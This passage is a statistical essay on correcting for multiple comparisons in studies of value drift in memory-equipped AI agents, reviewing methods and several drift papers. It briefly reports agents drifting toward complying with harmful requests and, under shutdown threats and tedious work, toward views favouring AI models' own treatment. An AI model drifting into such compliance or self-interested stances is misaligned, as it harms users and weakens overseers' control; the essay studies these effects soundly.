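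That wording is correct, thanks to "expect" and "on average". It would be clearer if it said that the average is over repetitions of the experiment, since "among the ladders we call significant" could suggest an average over non-empty lists, which nobody can guarantee. In this study the distinction hardly matters. About 95% of ladders passed, so an empty list was never likely. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also gives a tighter limit, which is 5% multiplied by the share of tests with no real effect. If ten of the 100 ladders had no effect, the limit would be 0.5%. Both limits assume independent tests, however, and the ladders share their comparison statements. (Correlated tests are the subject of the next section.)

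### The price in runs

A stricter cut-off makes real drift harder to detect. If z is the z-score a result must exceed, the number of runs per group needed for 80% power is approximately

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the true standardized effect and 0.84 is the z-score that 80% of a normal distribution lies below. For one test at the 5% level, z is 1.96 and the squared term is 7.85. With Bonferroni over 60 tests, z is 3.34 and the squared term is 17.5, so the study needs about 2.2 times as many runs.

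| Tests under Bonferroni | Cut-off for each p-value | Runs per group to detect d = 0.5 | Relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 63 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 84 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 107 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 120 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 0.00083 | 140 | 2.2 |
| 1,440 | 0.000035 | 199 | 3.2 |

Each added test requires the most extra runs when there are few tests. Going from 1 test to 10 adds 44 runs per group, while going from 60 to 1,440 adds only 59.

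A team that corrects without adding runs loses a lot of statistical power. With 50 runs per group, the chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.5 falls from about 70% to about 20%, and for d = 0.8 it falls from 98% to a little over 70%. Significant estimates also become more exaggerated, because an estimate must now reach about d = 0.67 to be significant.

Benjamini-Hochberg requires fewer runs, especially when many dimensions drift. If four dimensions pass, the cut-off is 0.0033 and the study needs roughly 1.8 times as many runs as a single test, while if 30 pass, the cut-off is 0.025 and it needs about 1.2 times as many. Benjamini and Hochberg simulated families of 4 to 64 tests and found that every method lost power as the number of tests grew, but theirs kept substantially more power than the familywise methods.

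*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists overly conservative familywise corrections among the mistakes that well-meaning evaluators make with small samples. Arawjo's software still applies a familywise correction when it compares several models.

When researchers compute p-values by shuffling their data, strict cut-offs also require more shuffles. Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the positions on each ladder 200 times and counted how often the shuffled data predicted choices at least as well as the real data. If the real ordering counts as one of the possible orderings, which is the standard way to avoid p-values of zero, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni cut-off over 100 tests is 0.0005, which no ladder could meet however strong its effect. Benjamini-Hochberg can still find significant results, but only if at least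 ten ladders reach the minimum p-value. A team that tests 60 dimensions for drift by shuffling needs at least 1,199 shuffles per dimension for any result to pass Bonferroni or Holm.

### Which tests belong in one family

Every correction needs a number of tests to correct for, and two papers from 2026 show how differently researchers choose it.

In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared changes in the writing of 412 people over the years with changes in language models' output on matching topics. They studied drift in style and content, not values, but the statistical problem is the same. For each model and condition, they tested whether human writing fluctuated more than the model's on each of 20 features, such as sentence length and agreeableness. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately to each set of 20 tests, and between 14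 and 16 features remained significant in each of the main comparisons. They did not correct their tests of total drift because there were few of them.

That reason is weak. The main table contains 18 drift tests, and a robustness check adds 27 more, which the paper also leaves uncorrected on the grounds that there are "only nine tests per space". Nine independent tests have a 37% chance of at least one false positive, and 27 have a 75% chance. The main drift results are still strong, because every p-value that favours the hypothesis of greater human drift is below 0.0001 and would remain significant under any of the corrections. In the robustness check, one p-value is 0.042, for a measure of how winding each writer's path was. It would not be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, whether applied to all 27 tests (cut-off 0.024) or only to its own group of nine (cut-off 0.039). Cao and colleagues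 call this result marginal and base no claims on it.

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had three language models review 465 proposed code changes to test whether the models used more tokens on code with a worse quality score. They put all 42 exploratory tests, across all three models, in a single Benjamini-Hochberg family. They argued that the family should be based on the exploratory claims the paper makes, not the rows in one model's results.

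The preregistered tests were treated separately. Three hypotheses about particular flaws in the code got a Holm correction within each model. The main hypothesis got no correction, because correction guards against having several chances to succeed, and this hypothesis instead required the models to agree. The effect had to have the predicted sign in all three models and be significant in at least two. If there were no effect, this would happen about 0.1% of the time if the models' results were independent and 2.5% of the time if they always agreed.

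Two tests gave the same p-value, 0.041, but led to different conclusions only because one was preregistered and the other was exploratory. For Claude Sonnet 5, the value comes from the preregistered test of code quality's effect on total cost, and it counts as support for the main hypothesis. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it comes from an exploratory analysis of the cost of fixing the code, and correction raises it to 0.064, which isn't significant.

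Splitting a battery into families can help or hurt a particular result. If the five smallest of the 60 p-values listed earlier all belong to the 30 refusal categories, and those 30 are treated as their own family, Benjamini-Hochberg passes all five instead of four, and Holm passes two instead of one. If instead 0.0030 is the only small p-value among the 20 value scales, it fails in a family of 20, where its cut-off is 0.0025. It passed in the family of 60 because the other small p-values raised its cut-off. Splitting also gives each family its own 5% allowance. If the agent is stable and the team corrects three independent families separately, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

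Adding tests can make Benjamini-Hochberg less strict. Suppose the team adds 20 dimensions that memory is bound to affect, such as how often the agent mentions earlier tasks, and all 20 get tiny p-values. The p-value of 0.0048 moves from rank 5 of 60 to rank 25 of 80, its cut-off rises from 0.0042 to 0.0156, and it becomes significant. A family for Benjamini-Hochberg should therefore leave out manipulation checks and other tests that are almost certain to be significant. Adding tests to Bonferroni always makes it stricter.

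*Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* reviews conflicting views on whether medical trials with several treatment arms need correction. Some statisticians argue that no correction is necessary when each arm tests a distinct treatment, since nobody would correct across separate trials of those treatments. Others add that several doses of one treatment do need correction. By this reasoning, a drift study could test three different language models without correction, but should correct across memories of 50, 100 and 200 tasks. The review objects that a single paper usually reports all the arms and interprets them relative to each other, as drift papers with several models also do.

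In *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers should correct if and only if they emphasize some results because of their small p-values. The family to correct over is the set of tests from which they picked those results. A team that scans 60 dimensions and puts the most significant one in its abstract has a family of 60, even if it argues that value scales and refusals are different topics. If it would have highlighted only a refusal category, its family is the 30 refusal categories. Control checks that it would report regardless of the result belong to neither family.

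The rule also covers tests that a paper doesn't show. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published accuracy scores of nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. A ranking of nine models has eight gaps between neighbours, but Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. The study of lunar phases and cataract surgery likewise counted all 276 of its pairs. Three of the eight gaps in the ranking weren't significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two models.

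The main weakness of Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is that it depends on which results authors emphasize, and they decide this after seeing the p-values. A team can avoid this by writing down in advance which results it might highlight.

### The case against adjusting at all

The best-known opponent of corrections is Kenneth Rothman, the founding editor of *Epidemiology*, who argued in 1990 that multiple comparisons need no adjustments. *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data* summarises his argument that corrections reduce false positives but miss real associations. They also assume a "universal null hypothesis" that attributes findings to chance, which Rothman thought contradicted the premise of empirical research that nature follows discoverable laws. *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* calls his position extreme but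 says that statisticians do not uniformly agree.

Chance is a plausible explanation for apparent drift, since a language model's output is partly random. Rothman's objection to the null hypothesis still has some merit. Memory changes the prompt, and almost any change to a prompt probably shifts the average score a little, so the hypothesis of exactly zero drift may be false on every dimension. A significant result would then never be a false positive in the strict sense, but it could still be badly misleading. If the true shift is d = 0.01 and there are 50 runs per group, the estimates that reach significance average nearly d = 0.5 in magnitude and point in the wrong direction more than 40% of the time.

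Missed effects are a more serious problem. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* recounts a later argument by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland that automatic correction can be dangerous when false negatives do serious harm, as with an airport metal detector. Drift in refusals is a similar case, because missing that an agent has started to help with dangerous chemistry could do far more harm than a false alarm that another hundred runs would clear up. This is a good reason to screen refusal categories leniently, for instance with a false discovery rate of 20%, and then test any apparent drift in new runs. It doesn't justify presenting the uncorrected results of the screen as established drift.

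Althouse, another critic cited by Hoffmann and colleagues, would have researchers report every test they ran and let readers weigh the results. He also finds it absurd to correct for every test in a paper, including routine comparisons of the groups at the start, and worries that corrections reward researchers for splitting a project into many papers with one hypothesis each. Full reporting is a good idea under any policy, but Hoffmann and colleagues accept it as a substitute for correction only if researchers give all the results roughly equal weight in both their tables and their interpretation. For a drift study, that would mean publishing 60 estimates without naming any dimension as the one that drifted. Few teams would be satisfied with that, and most readers would pick out the largest change themselves.

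Rubin objects that the need for correction depends on what a team concludes from its tests. If the team will claim drift when any of 60 dimensions is significant, it is testing a joint hypothesis and must correct. If it tests 60 separate hypotheses and draws a conclusion about each from its own test alone, it need not correct, because each conclusion has its own 5% error rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues reply that researchers can exploit this distinction. They imagine a company that tests three doses of a drug, finds that only the third works, and decides to sell that one, saying it was testing three individual hypotheses. Each conclusion follows from its own test, but the company had three chances to end up with a product. A team that tests 60 dimensions for drift and writes a paper about the one significant result is in the same position. Rubin is right that the error rate of each separate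 test stays at 5%. But nobody reads the unremarkable results, so 5% isn't the error rate of the claims that reach readers.

Opponents and defenders of correction also disagree about exploratory work. Hoffmann and colleagues quote Bender and Lange as requiring correction only in confirmatory studies, while Althouse and Rutherford hold that correction, if it is ever necessary, matters most for unplanned analyses. The second view is more convincing for drift, because false drift is most common when a study uses a large battery of measures with no prior hypothesis. Such a study produces a list of leads, so controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense than controlling the familywise error rate.

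### A pilot in which nothing survived

Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) provide a small real case in *Memory Canonicalization*. They studied a neighbouring problem: two language models can interpret the same stored memory differently. Their remedy was to rewrite each memory before storage to make its conditions, dates and emotional tone explicit. They generated 176 artificial memories and gave them to three models in three versions: the raw text, a clarified text, and a clarified text with the emotional tone added. They then scored how well the models agreed on facts and how consistently they handled emotion.

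Comparing three pairs of versions on two scores gives six tests, of which one was significant before correction. Emotional consistency, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.050 higher for the full rewrite than for the raw text (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.086, p = 0.010). The other five p-values ranged from 0.103 to 0.721. The result fails the Bonferroni correction, whose cut-off for six tests is 0.05/6 = 0.0083. It also fails Holm, which applies the same cut-off to the smallest p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg uses higher cut-offs for the larger p-values, but none of them comes near its cut-off, so the result fails that correction too. Vadnere and Lonarkar describe the result as exploratory.

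A result that fails a correction doesn't show that the rewriting is useless. The effect of clarification on factual agreement was 0.009, but the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.033 or larger. Vadnere and Lonarkar estimate that they would have needed 10 to 15 times as many memories to detect an effect that small.

The verdict on emotional consistency was also close, because it depended on the choice of test. The p-value of 0.010 comes from a t-test, which compares averages. Vadnere and Lonarkar also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and copes better with the non-normal scores they expected. It gave a p-value of 0.006 for the same comparison. That is below 0.0083, so it would have passed all three corrections. According to the note under their table, none of the six tests reaches the threshold, but this is true only of the t-tests.

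They chose the comparisons, the tests and the correction after collecting the data, so they had no rule set in advance for which p-value counts. If all twelve p-values are treated as one family, the Bonferroni cut-off drops to 0.0042 and again none is significant under any of the three methods. To their credit, they based their conclusion on the less favourable test. A team that wanted a positive result could have reported only the Wilcoxon tests, corrected them for six comparisons, and claimed a significant finding.

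They also looked at the running averages five times before the study was complete. Early on, the clarified text seemed to improve factual agreement more reliably than anything else, but by the end that effect had almost vanished. If they had stopped at one of those points and tested, a correction for six comparisons would not have accounted for the extra looks.

The six tests also overlap. The gain of 0.050 from the raw text to the full rewrite is, apart from rounding, the sum of the gain from clarifying the text (0.018) and the gain from adding the emotional tone (0.031). The Bonferroni correction remains valid for tests linked in this way, but it corrects for six comparisons when the data contain only four separate ones.

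## Correlated dimensions and replies that share a history

The 60 tests in the hypothetical drift study are linked too, because every agent run supplies a score to all of them. A run whose notes record several blocked security requests may be more cautious in half the refusal categories and less playful on the persona traits, so those dimensions move together. Within a single dimension, replies from one run all draw on the same memory, so fifty of them hold less information than one reply from each of fifty runs. Statistical corrections can handle correlated dimensions, but they don't fix the mistake of counting fifty replies from one memory as fifty independent observations.

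### False positives that arrive together

A stable agent's 60 tests produce three false positives on average whether or not the dimensions are correlated, but correlation changes how those false positives are spread over studies. The table covers the case where nothing has drifted, scores are normally distributed, and every pair of dimensions has the same correlation across runs.

| Correlation between dimensions | Average false positives | Studies with none | Studies with ten or more |
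|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 34% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 68% | 9% |

When dimensions are correlated, most studies of a stable agent find fewer false changes than they would if the dimensions were independent, but a few find many more. At a correlation of 0.8, about 3% of studies would find significant changes on at least half the battery, and nearly all the changes in such a study would be in the same direction. If the group with memory happens to include a few unusually cautious runs, it will look more cautious on every dimension related to caution. When the dimensions are strongly correlated, twelve shifts in the same direction may be hardly more evidence than one, though someone who sees them will naturally think the pattern is too consistent to be chance.

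Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with real biological data in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. One of their datasets had about 65 metabolites (small molecules measured in urine), close to the size of the drift battery. They split the samples into two random groups 10,000 times, so that no difference between the groups could be real, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% each time. About 96% of the splits gave no significant results, consistent with the procedure's guarantee. The rest sometimes produced very many false findings, covering about 85% of the metabolites in the worst splits.

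Benjamini-Hochberg makes clusters of false positives larger. Its cut-off rises with the number of small p-values, so each false positive passes more easily when many occur together. The false discovery rate stays under 5% in Kanduri and colleagues' data only because the many empty lists count as zero in the average. A long list of drifted dimensions is therefore not much safer than a short one if the dimensions are closely related.

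### When Benjamini-Hochberg still holds

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to tests that meet a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset. In a drift study, this condition means roughly that a smaller p-value on a stable dimension never makes large p-values on the other dimensions more likely. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give the standard example of one-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed statistics. The guarantee would also hold for a team that tested only whether refusal rates had fallen, in categories that tend to rise and fall together.

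The hypothetical study isn't covered, because its tests are two-sided. A two-sided p-value is small after either a large rise or a large fall. These move a correlated dimension in opposite directions, so the standard proof doesn't apply. Some dimensions in the battery, such as attachment to tradition and appetite for novelty, are probably also negatively correlated.

For about twenty years, most statisticians who worked on the question believed that the guarantee held for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the example, 96% of the tested effects are zero and share a common source of noise, while the other 4% are real and respond to the same noise in the opposite direction. When the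 noise is strongly negative, the real effects look larger and loosen the cut-off just when the zero effects have unusually extreme scores. With a target of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases. With enough tests, the actual false discovery rate can reach at least 6.3% when the target is 5%. Nobody has yet proved what the worst case is for 60 correlated two-sided tests, but the general limit described below puts it under 23.4%. Lei designed the examples to inflate the rate, so ordinary batteries probably do better. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, points out that positive regression dependence is sufficient but not necessary, and that the procedure appears to work in many important situations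 that violate it. For a shortlist of dimensions to test again, a rate of 6% instead of 5% matters little, and the clusters are a bigger concern.

### Guarantees without assumptions

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that holds under any dependence at all. It divides the significance level by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is about 4.68 for 60 tests, and then runs Benjamini-Hochberg as usual. The same factor gives the general limit: without it, the false discovery rate can't exceed 4.68 × 5% = 23.4%, however the tests are related.

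The ordinary procedure found four drifted dimensions in the list of p-values that begins with 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0027 and 0.0030. Benjamini-Yekutieli finds none. It lowers the cut-off for the smallest p-value to 0.05/(60 × 4.68) = 0.00018 and the cut-off for the fourth to 0.00071, and none of the 60 p-values is below its cut-off.

Holm's method still finds one, and it is also valid under any dependence. The false discovery rate is never higher than the familywise error rate, so Holm controls both. Benjamini-Yekutieli has looser cut-offs than Bonferroni only from the fifth rank onwards, so it is a poor choice when a team expects three or four drifted dimensions. Kanduri and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for large biological datasets, where it made clusters of false findings rarer and smaller. In eight journals, though, under 2% of the DNA methylation papers that named a single correction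 used Benjamini-Yekutieli, while 31% used Benjamini-Hochberg.

Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) improved the procedure in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*. Their version never finds fewer results than the original and often finds more, with the same guarantee. In an example with 50 hypotheses, it found 15 results instead of 12, but it still finds nothing in the drift example.

A newer approach replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the agent has drifted, at odds that give the gambler no expected profit if the agent is stable. Wang and Ramdas devised a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH. With 60 dimensions and a 5% target, it lists k dimensions if each has an e-value of at least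 1,200/k.

Correlation doesn't matter because the proof only adds averages, and averages add up in the same way whether or not the quantities are related. Each stable dimension on a list of k adds 1/k to the false share of the list. Since its e-value is at least 1,200/k, that contribution is at most its e-value divided by 1,200. The e-values of stable dimensions average at most 1, so the expected false share is at most 60/1,200, or 5%.

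This generality makes real shifts harder to detect. One simple conversion given by Wang and Ramdas, 1/√p − 1, turns the p-value of 0.0004 into an e-value of 49, but a dimension flagged on its own needs an e-value of 1,200. A likelihood ratio, which is a more direct kind of e-value, would reach only about 530 even if the team had correctly predicted the exact size and direction of the shift. Wang and Ramdas describe ways to boost e-values when their distribution is known, but *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) still calls e-BH conservative in practice.

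E-values are more attractive for monitoring. An ordinary p-value is no longer valid if a team keeps adding runs until the result looks convincing, but suitably constructed e-values remain valid in that case. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still controls the false discovery rate when researchers use the data to decide when to stop. A company that checks its deployed agents for drift every week could use e-values, but a team with a fixed number of runs has better options.

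### Shuffling the labels

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence, which wastes power when dimensions are correlated. A permutation test measures the dependence from the study's own data. In the hypothetical study, with 50 new runs and 50 runs with memory, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the groups on each of the 60 dimensions, divided by its standard error.
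2. Shuffle the labels "new" and "with memory" at random among the 100 runs. Each run keeps all 60 of its scores.
3. Recalculate all 60 statistics with the shuffled labels, and write down only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat the shuffling several thousand times.
5. Take the 95th percentile of these largest values as the threshold. Every dimension whose statistic in the real data exceeds it is significant.

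If memory has no effect, the real labels are no different from any shuffled set, so the largest real statistic has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A false positive can occur only if it does, so the familywise error rate is 5%. Shuffling preserves the correlations between dimensions because each run's scores stay together. If caution and refusal rise together in the real runs, they also rise together in the shuffled data, and the largest of the 60 statistics is typically smaller than it would be if the dimensions were unrelated.

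The table shows the approximate thresholds under the same assumptions as before, and how many dimensions in the running example would pass. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.00083 in every row.

| Correlation between dimensions | Threshold as a z-score | Equivalent p-value | Significant dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.18 | 0.0015 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.84 | 0.0045 | 4 |

The gain is small at moderate correlations and large at high ones. At a correlation of 0.8, this method finds as many dimensions as Benjamini-Hochberg, with a stronger guarantee.

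It also needs fewer shuffles than separate tests with Bonferroni, which require 1,199. Its threshold already includes the correction, so 1,000 shuffles are enough to estimate a usable threshold.

Westfall and Young set out corrections of this kind in 1993. Later versions work in steps. After the largest statistics pass the threshold, they compute a new one from the remaining dimensions, which can add findings but not remove any. Arawjo recommends one such version, by Romano and Wolf, for AI evaluations with many related comparisons and at least about 30 test items, because it was unstable with fewer items in simulations.

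The shuffling has to match the design. If the team tested the same 50 runs before and after they gathered memory, it should swap "before" and "after" within each run, not across runs. If it tested three models, it should shuffle within each model. If it tested all the new runs in March and all the runs with memory in April, the labels are not interchangeable even when memory has no effect, and shuffling can't fix that. A significant result means only that the groups differ in some way. Memory that made scores more variable without changing their average could make a significant result more likely, although equal group sizes and the division by the standard error in step 1 mostly prevent this.

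Kanduri and colleagues also suggest counting the significant results in each shuffled dataset, to see how many the correlations alone can produce. If the real data had significant results on twelve dimensions, and 6% of the shuffled datasets had twelve or more, the number of significant results would be weak evidence of drift, however well the twelve dimensions fitted together.

### Shrinking noisy dimensions toward a common mean

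All the methods so far change the cut-off, not the estimates. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) recommends changing the estimates instead, using a multilevel model. The model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data.

Suppose a dimension has an observed shift y with standard error s, and that the true shifts across the battery have mean μ and standard deviation τ. If these are normally distributed, the best estimate of the true shift is

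w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

When the true shifts vary a lot compared with the noise, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. As that variation shrinks, w falls toward 0 and the model pulls every dimension's estimate closer to the common mean. Gelman, Hill and Yajima call this partial pooling.

In the hypothetical study, s is 0.2 in standardized units. If the 60 observed shifts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, most of that spread is noise. The variance left for real differences is 0.25² − 0.2² = 0.0225, so τ is 0.15 and w is 0.36. For the dimension with the p-value of 0.0004, the observed shift of about d = 0.71 shrinks to 0.26, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.49. Shrinkage reduces the exaggeration of selected results, and the new estimate still suggests drift on that dimension, but a small or moderate shift rather than a large one.

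Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model on a classic problem about coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. They ran 1,000 simulations with small true differences between the schools and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each. The ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of its significant results had the right sign. The multilevel model, without any correction for multiple testing, found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant results had the right sign.

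They also object to the aim of the usual corrections. Like Rothman, they doubt that any effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

The model is harder to justify for a drift battery than for eight schools. The schools all measured the same thing, so it was reasonable to treat their effects as draws from one distribution, but a shift in malware refusals and a shift in humour have no obvious common distribution. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that models for studies with many unlike outcomes take more work. A team could let the value scales, persona traits and refusal categories each have their own mean and spread. But if refusals of malware requests collapse while the other 29 categories stay stable, a model that assumes normally distributed shifts will pull toward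 zero the one change a safety team most needs to see. A distribution with heavier tails, which allows for a few large shifts, reduces this problem.

Correlated noise is a further problem. Each school ran its own experiment, so chance errors in one were independent of those in another. In the drift study, all 60 scores come from the same runs, so their errors can be correlated. If the group with memory happens to contain several cautious runs, a model that ignores this will treat the shared chance shift as a real common mean and pull the other dimensions toward it. To avoid this, the model has to include the correlations between dimensions within runs.

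Researchers can also cite the argument without meeting its conditions. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements, applied no correction and cited Gelman and colleagues. Its models had random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. These effects pool information about participants and conclusions, but they shrink the comparisons being tested only if the comparisons are themselves modelled as draws from a common distribution. A drift study with a random effect for each agent run and 60 ordinary tests would still need a correction.

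### Fifty replies from one memory

Every method above assumes that the individual p-values or standard errors are right. They are easy to get wrong in studies of agents, because a single run can produce any number of replies.

Suppose a team collects 50 replies on one dimension from each of 10 runs per group, which gives 500 replies per group. The replies within a run resemble each other because they come from the same memory. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in replies that comes from differences between runs. If ρ is 0.2, a fifth of the variation is between runs and the rest is within them.

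For k replies per run, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be for independent replies by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8.

The 500 replies therefore carry only as much information as 500/10.8, or about 46, independent ones. If the team analyses them as 500 independent replies, its standard error is too small by a factor of √10.8, or 3.3. In a stable agent, the z-score will then vary between about −6.5 and 6.5 instead of between about −2 and 2. The cutoff for drift, 1.96, is now only 0.6 true standard errors from zero, so a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 55% of the time.

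The Bonferroni correction hardly helps. Its cut-off for 60 tests is a z-score of 3.34, which is about one true standard error, so a stable dimension exceeds it 31% of the time. If all 60 dimensions had the same intraclass correlation, a completely stable agent would show about 33 significant changes without the correction and about 19 with it.

Collecting more replies per run makes the error worse.

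| Runs per group | Replies per run | Independent replies they are worth | False positive rate at a nominal 5% | Rate per dimension after Bonferroni over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 46 | 55% | 31% |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 85% | 74% |
| 50 | 10 | 179 | 24% | 5% |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 5% | 0.08% |

If replies within a run have a correlation of 0.2, then 10 runs can't provide more information than 10/0.2 = 50 independent replies, however many replies each run contains. Spreading 500 replies evenly over 50 runs instead of 10 is equivalent to having nearly four times as many independent replies.

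Evaluations of language models have the same problem when test questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, standard errors that allowed for the grouping were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored it. The paper also cites Evan Miller, who found ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks.

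The simplest remedy is to average the 50 replies in each run into one score and compare 10 scores with 10 scores. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations of the individual replies has a p-value of 0.0016 when analysed as 500 replies per group, but about 0.35 when analysed as 10 run averages per group. Averaging 50 replies removes most of the noise within each run, but it can't remove the differences between runs.

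A multilevel model with a random effect for each run does much the same and works better when runs have different numbers of replies. But it can fail without warning. In an early version of the simulation just mentioned, the software estimated the variation between groups as exactly zero and so treated grouped answers as independent. Teams using this kind of model should check the estimated variation between runs and compare the result with the simple averages.

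Permutation tests also have to shuffle whole runs, because the labels belong to runs. Shuffling the labels of individual replies breaks up the runs and gives a threshold that is far too low. A test with few runs can prove little. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1 and the test can't be significant at the 5% level, however many replies each run contains.

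What counts as a separate run depends on the claim. A team could let one agent work through 200 tasks, copy its memory 50 times and question each copy. The copies would show precisely how that memory changes the agent's replies. But because every copy carries the same notes, they would count as only one history in a study of what 200 tasks of experience do to agents in general. To support the general claim, the team needs agents that started separately and built up their own memories. If those agents all did the same 200 tasks in the same order, the result might still be specific to that sequence, so it is better to vary the tasks between runs as well.

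## What published drift studies did with their many outcomes

Four studies from 2026 show how researchers have handled large sets of measures. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* measured agents' political attitudes after different kinds of work. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tracked the cultural values that the researchers had assigned to simulated people. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared personality scores before and after imagined life events. Zhao and colleagues tested whether memories of harmless work make agents carry out harmful requests more often.

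None of the four drift studies names a primary outcome, which is the measure chosen in advance to test the main claim. None mentions preregistration either, although other researchers have preregistered experiments on cheating among agents. Only one reports a correction for multiple testing, whereas even the small pilot on rewriting agents' memories corrected for its six tests.

| Study | Outcomes | Possible or actual comparisons | Correction reported |
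|---|---|---|---|
| *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* | 6 political attitudes | 108 simple contrasts, up to 558 in all | none |
| Atif and colleagues | 2 value axes, scored in two ways | 45 tests of what predicts a failed persona; none of drift itself | none |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 personality traits | 605 for movement, 297 for direction, over 3,000 for gender and continent | Benjamini-Hochberg within each family |
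| Zhao and colleagues | attack success on 3 benchmarks | 21 overall, more than 200 by category | none |

A result can be right even if it wasn't corrected for multiple comparisons. Each of these studies has some claims that would hold up under any such correction and others that probably wouldn't.

### Political attitudes after tedious work

In the overwork experiment, each agent played "Worker C", who summarizes a technical document for a four-person team. The researchers varied four things:

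- The manager either accepted the work quickly with specific feedback, or rejected it for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- Pay was equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or skewed towards a system run by humans.
- The manager was either collaborative or curt.
- Half the agents learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced.

The design had 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions, and the researchers ran 3,680 sessions across them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent then answered questions about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

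Each attitude in each model has six simple contrasts. The work, the manager and the threat give one each, and comparing equal pay with each unequal scheme gives three. Six attitudes and three models make 108 contrasts, which would produce 5.4 false positives on average at the 5% level. If the researchers also looked at combinations of factors, such as tedious work under a curt manager, they would have 31 separate contrasts per attitude in each model, or 558 in total, and could expect about 28 false positives.

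The researchers report no p-values, but their main result would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Doubts about the system's legitimacy grew after tedious work in all three models, most of all in Sonnet (d = −0.6). Sonnet did three of the five runs in the experiment. Even if it had only a fifth of the sessions, this effect would have a z-score of about 8, and a Bonferroni correction over all 558 contrasts requires only 3.9. Agreement between models also guards against false positives. If nothing had an effect, the chance that any of the 36 contrasts would be significant in the same direction in all three models would be about 0.1%.

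Besides its shifts on redistribution and unions, Sonnet alone became more critical of inequality and more inclined to think that AI companies should treat their models fairly. These four results are weaker than they look. They all point in the same political direction, so they may amount to little more than one finding if the attitudes are correlated. Sonnet may also have had much more data, with 2,208 sessions against 736 for each of the other models if the five runs were equal in size. A true shift of d = 0.15 would then have a 94% chance of reaching significance in Sonnet but only a 53% chance in either of the others. To show that Sonnet differs, the researchers would have to test the difference between the models directly. They could also check whether each of the four shifts recurs in all three Sonnet runs.

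The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces. Among politically relevant words, "unionize" and "hierarchy" most distinguished the agents that had done tedious work. This is a vivid illustration but poor evidence, because some words will always top such a list, and the researchers included only political words in this one.

The follow-up experiment is closest to value drift because it involves memory. Agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the work. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents that read notes from agents given tedious work expressed more radical attitudes on average.

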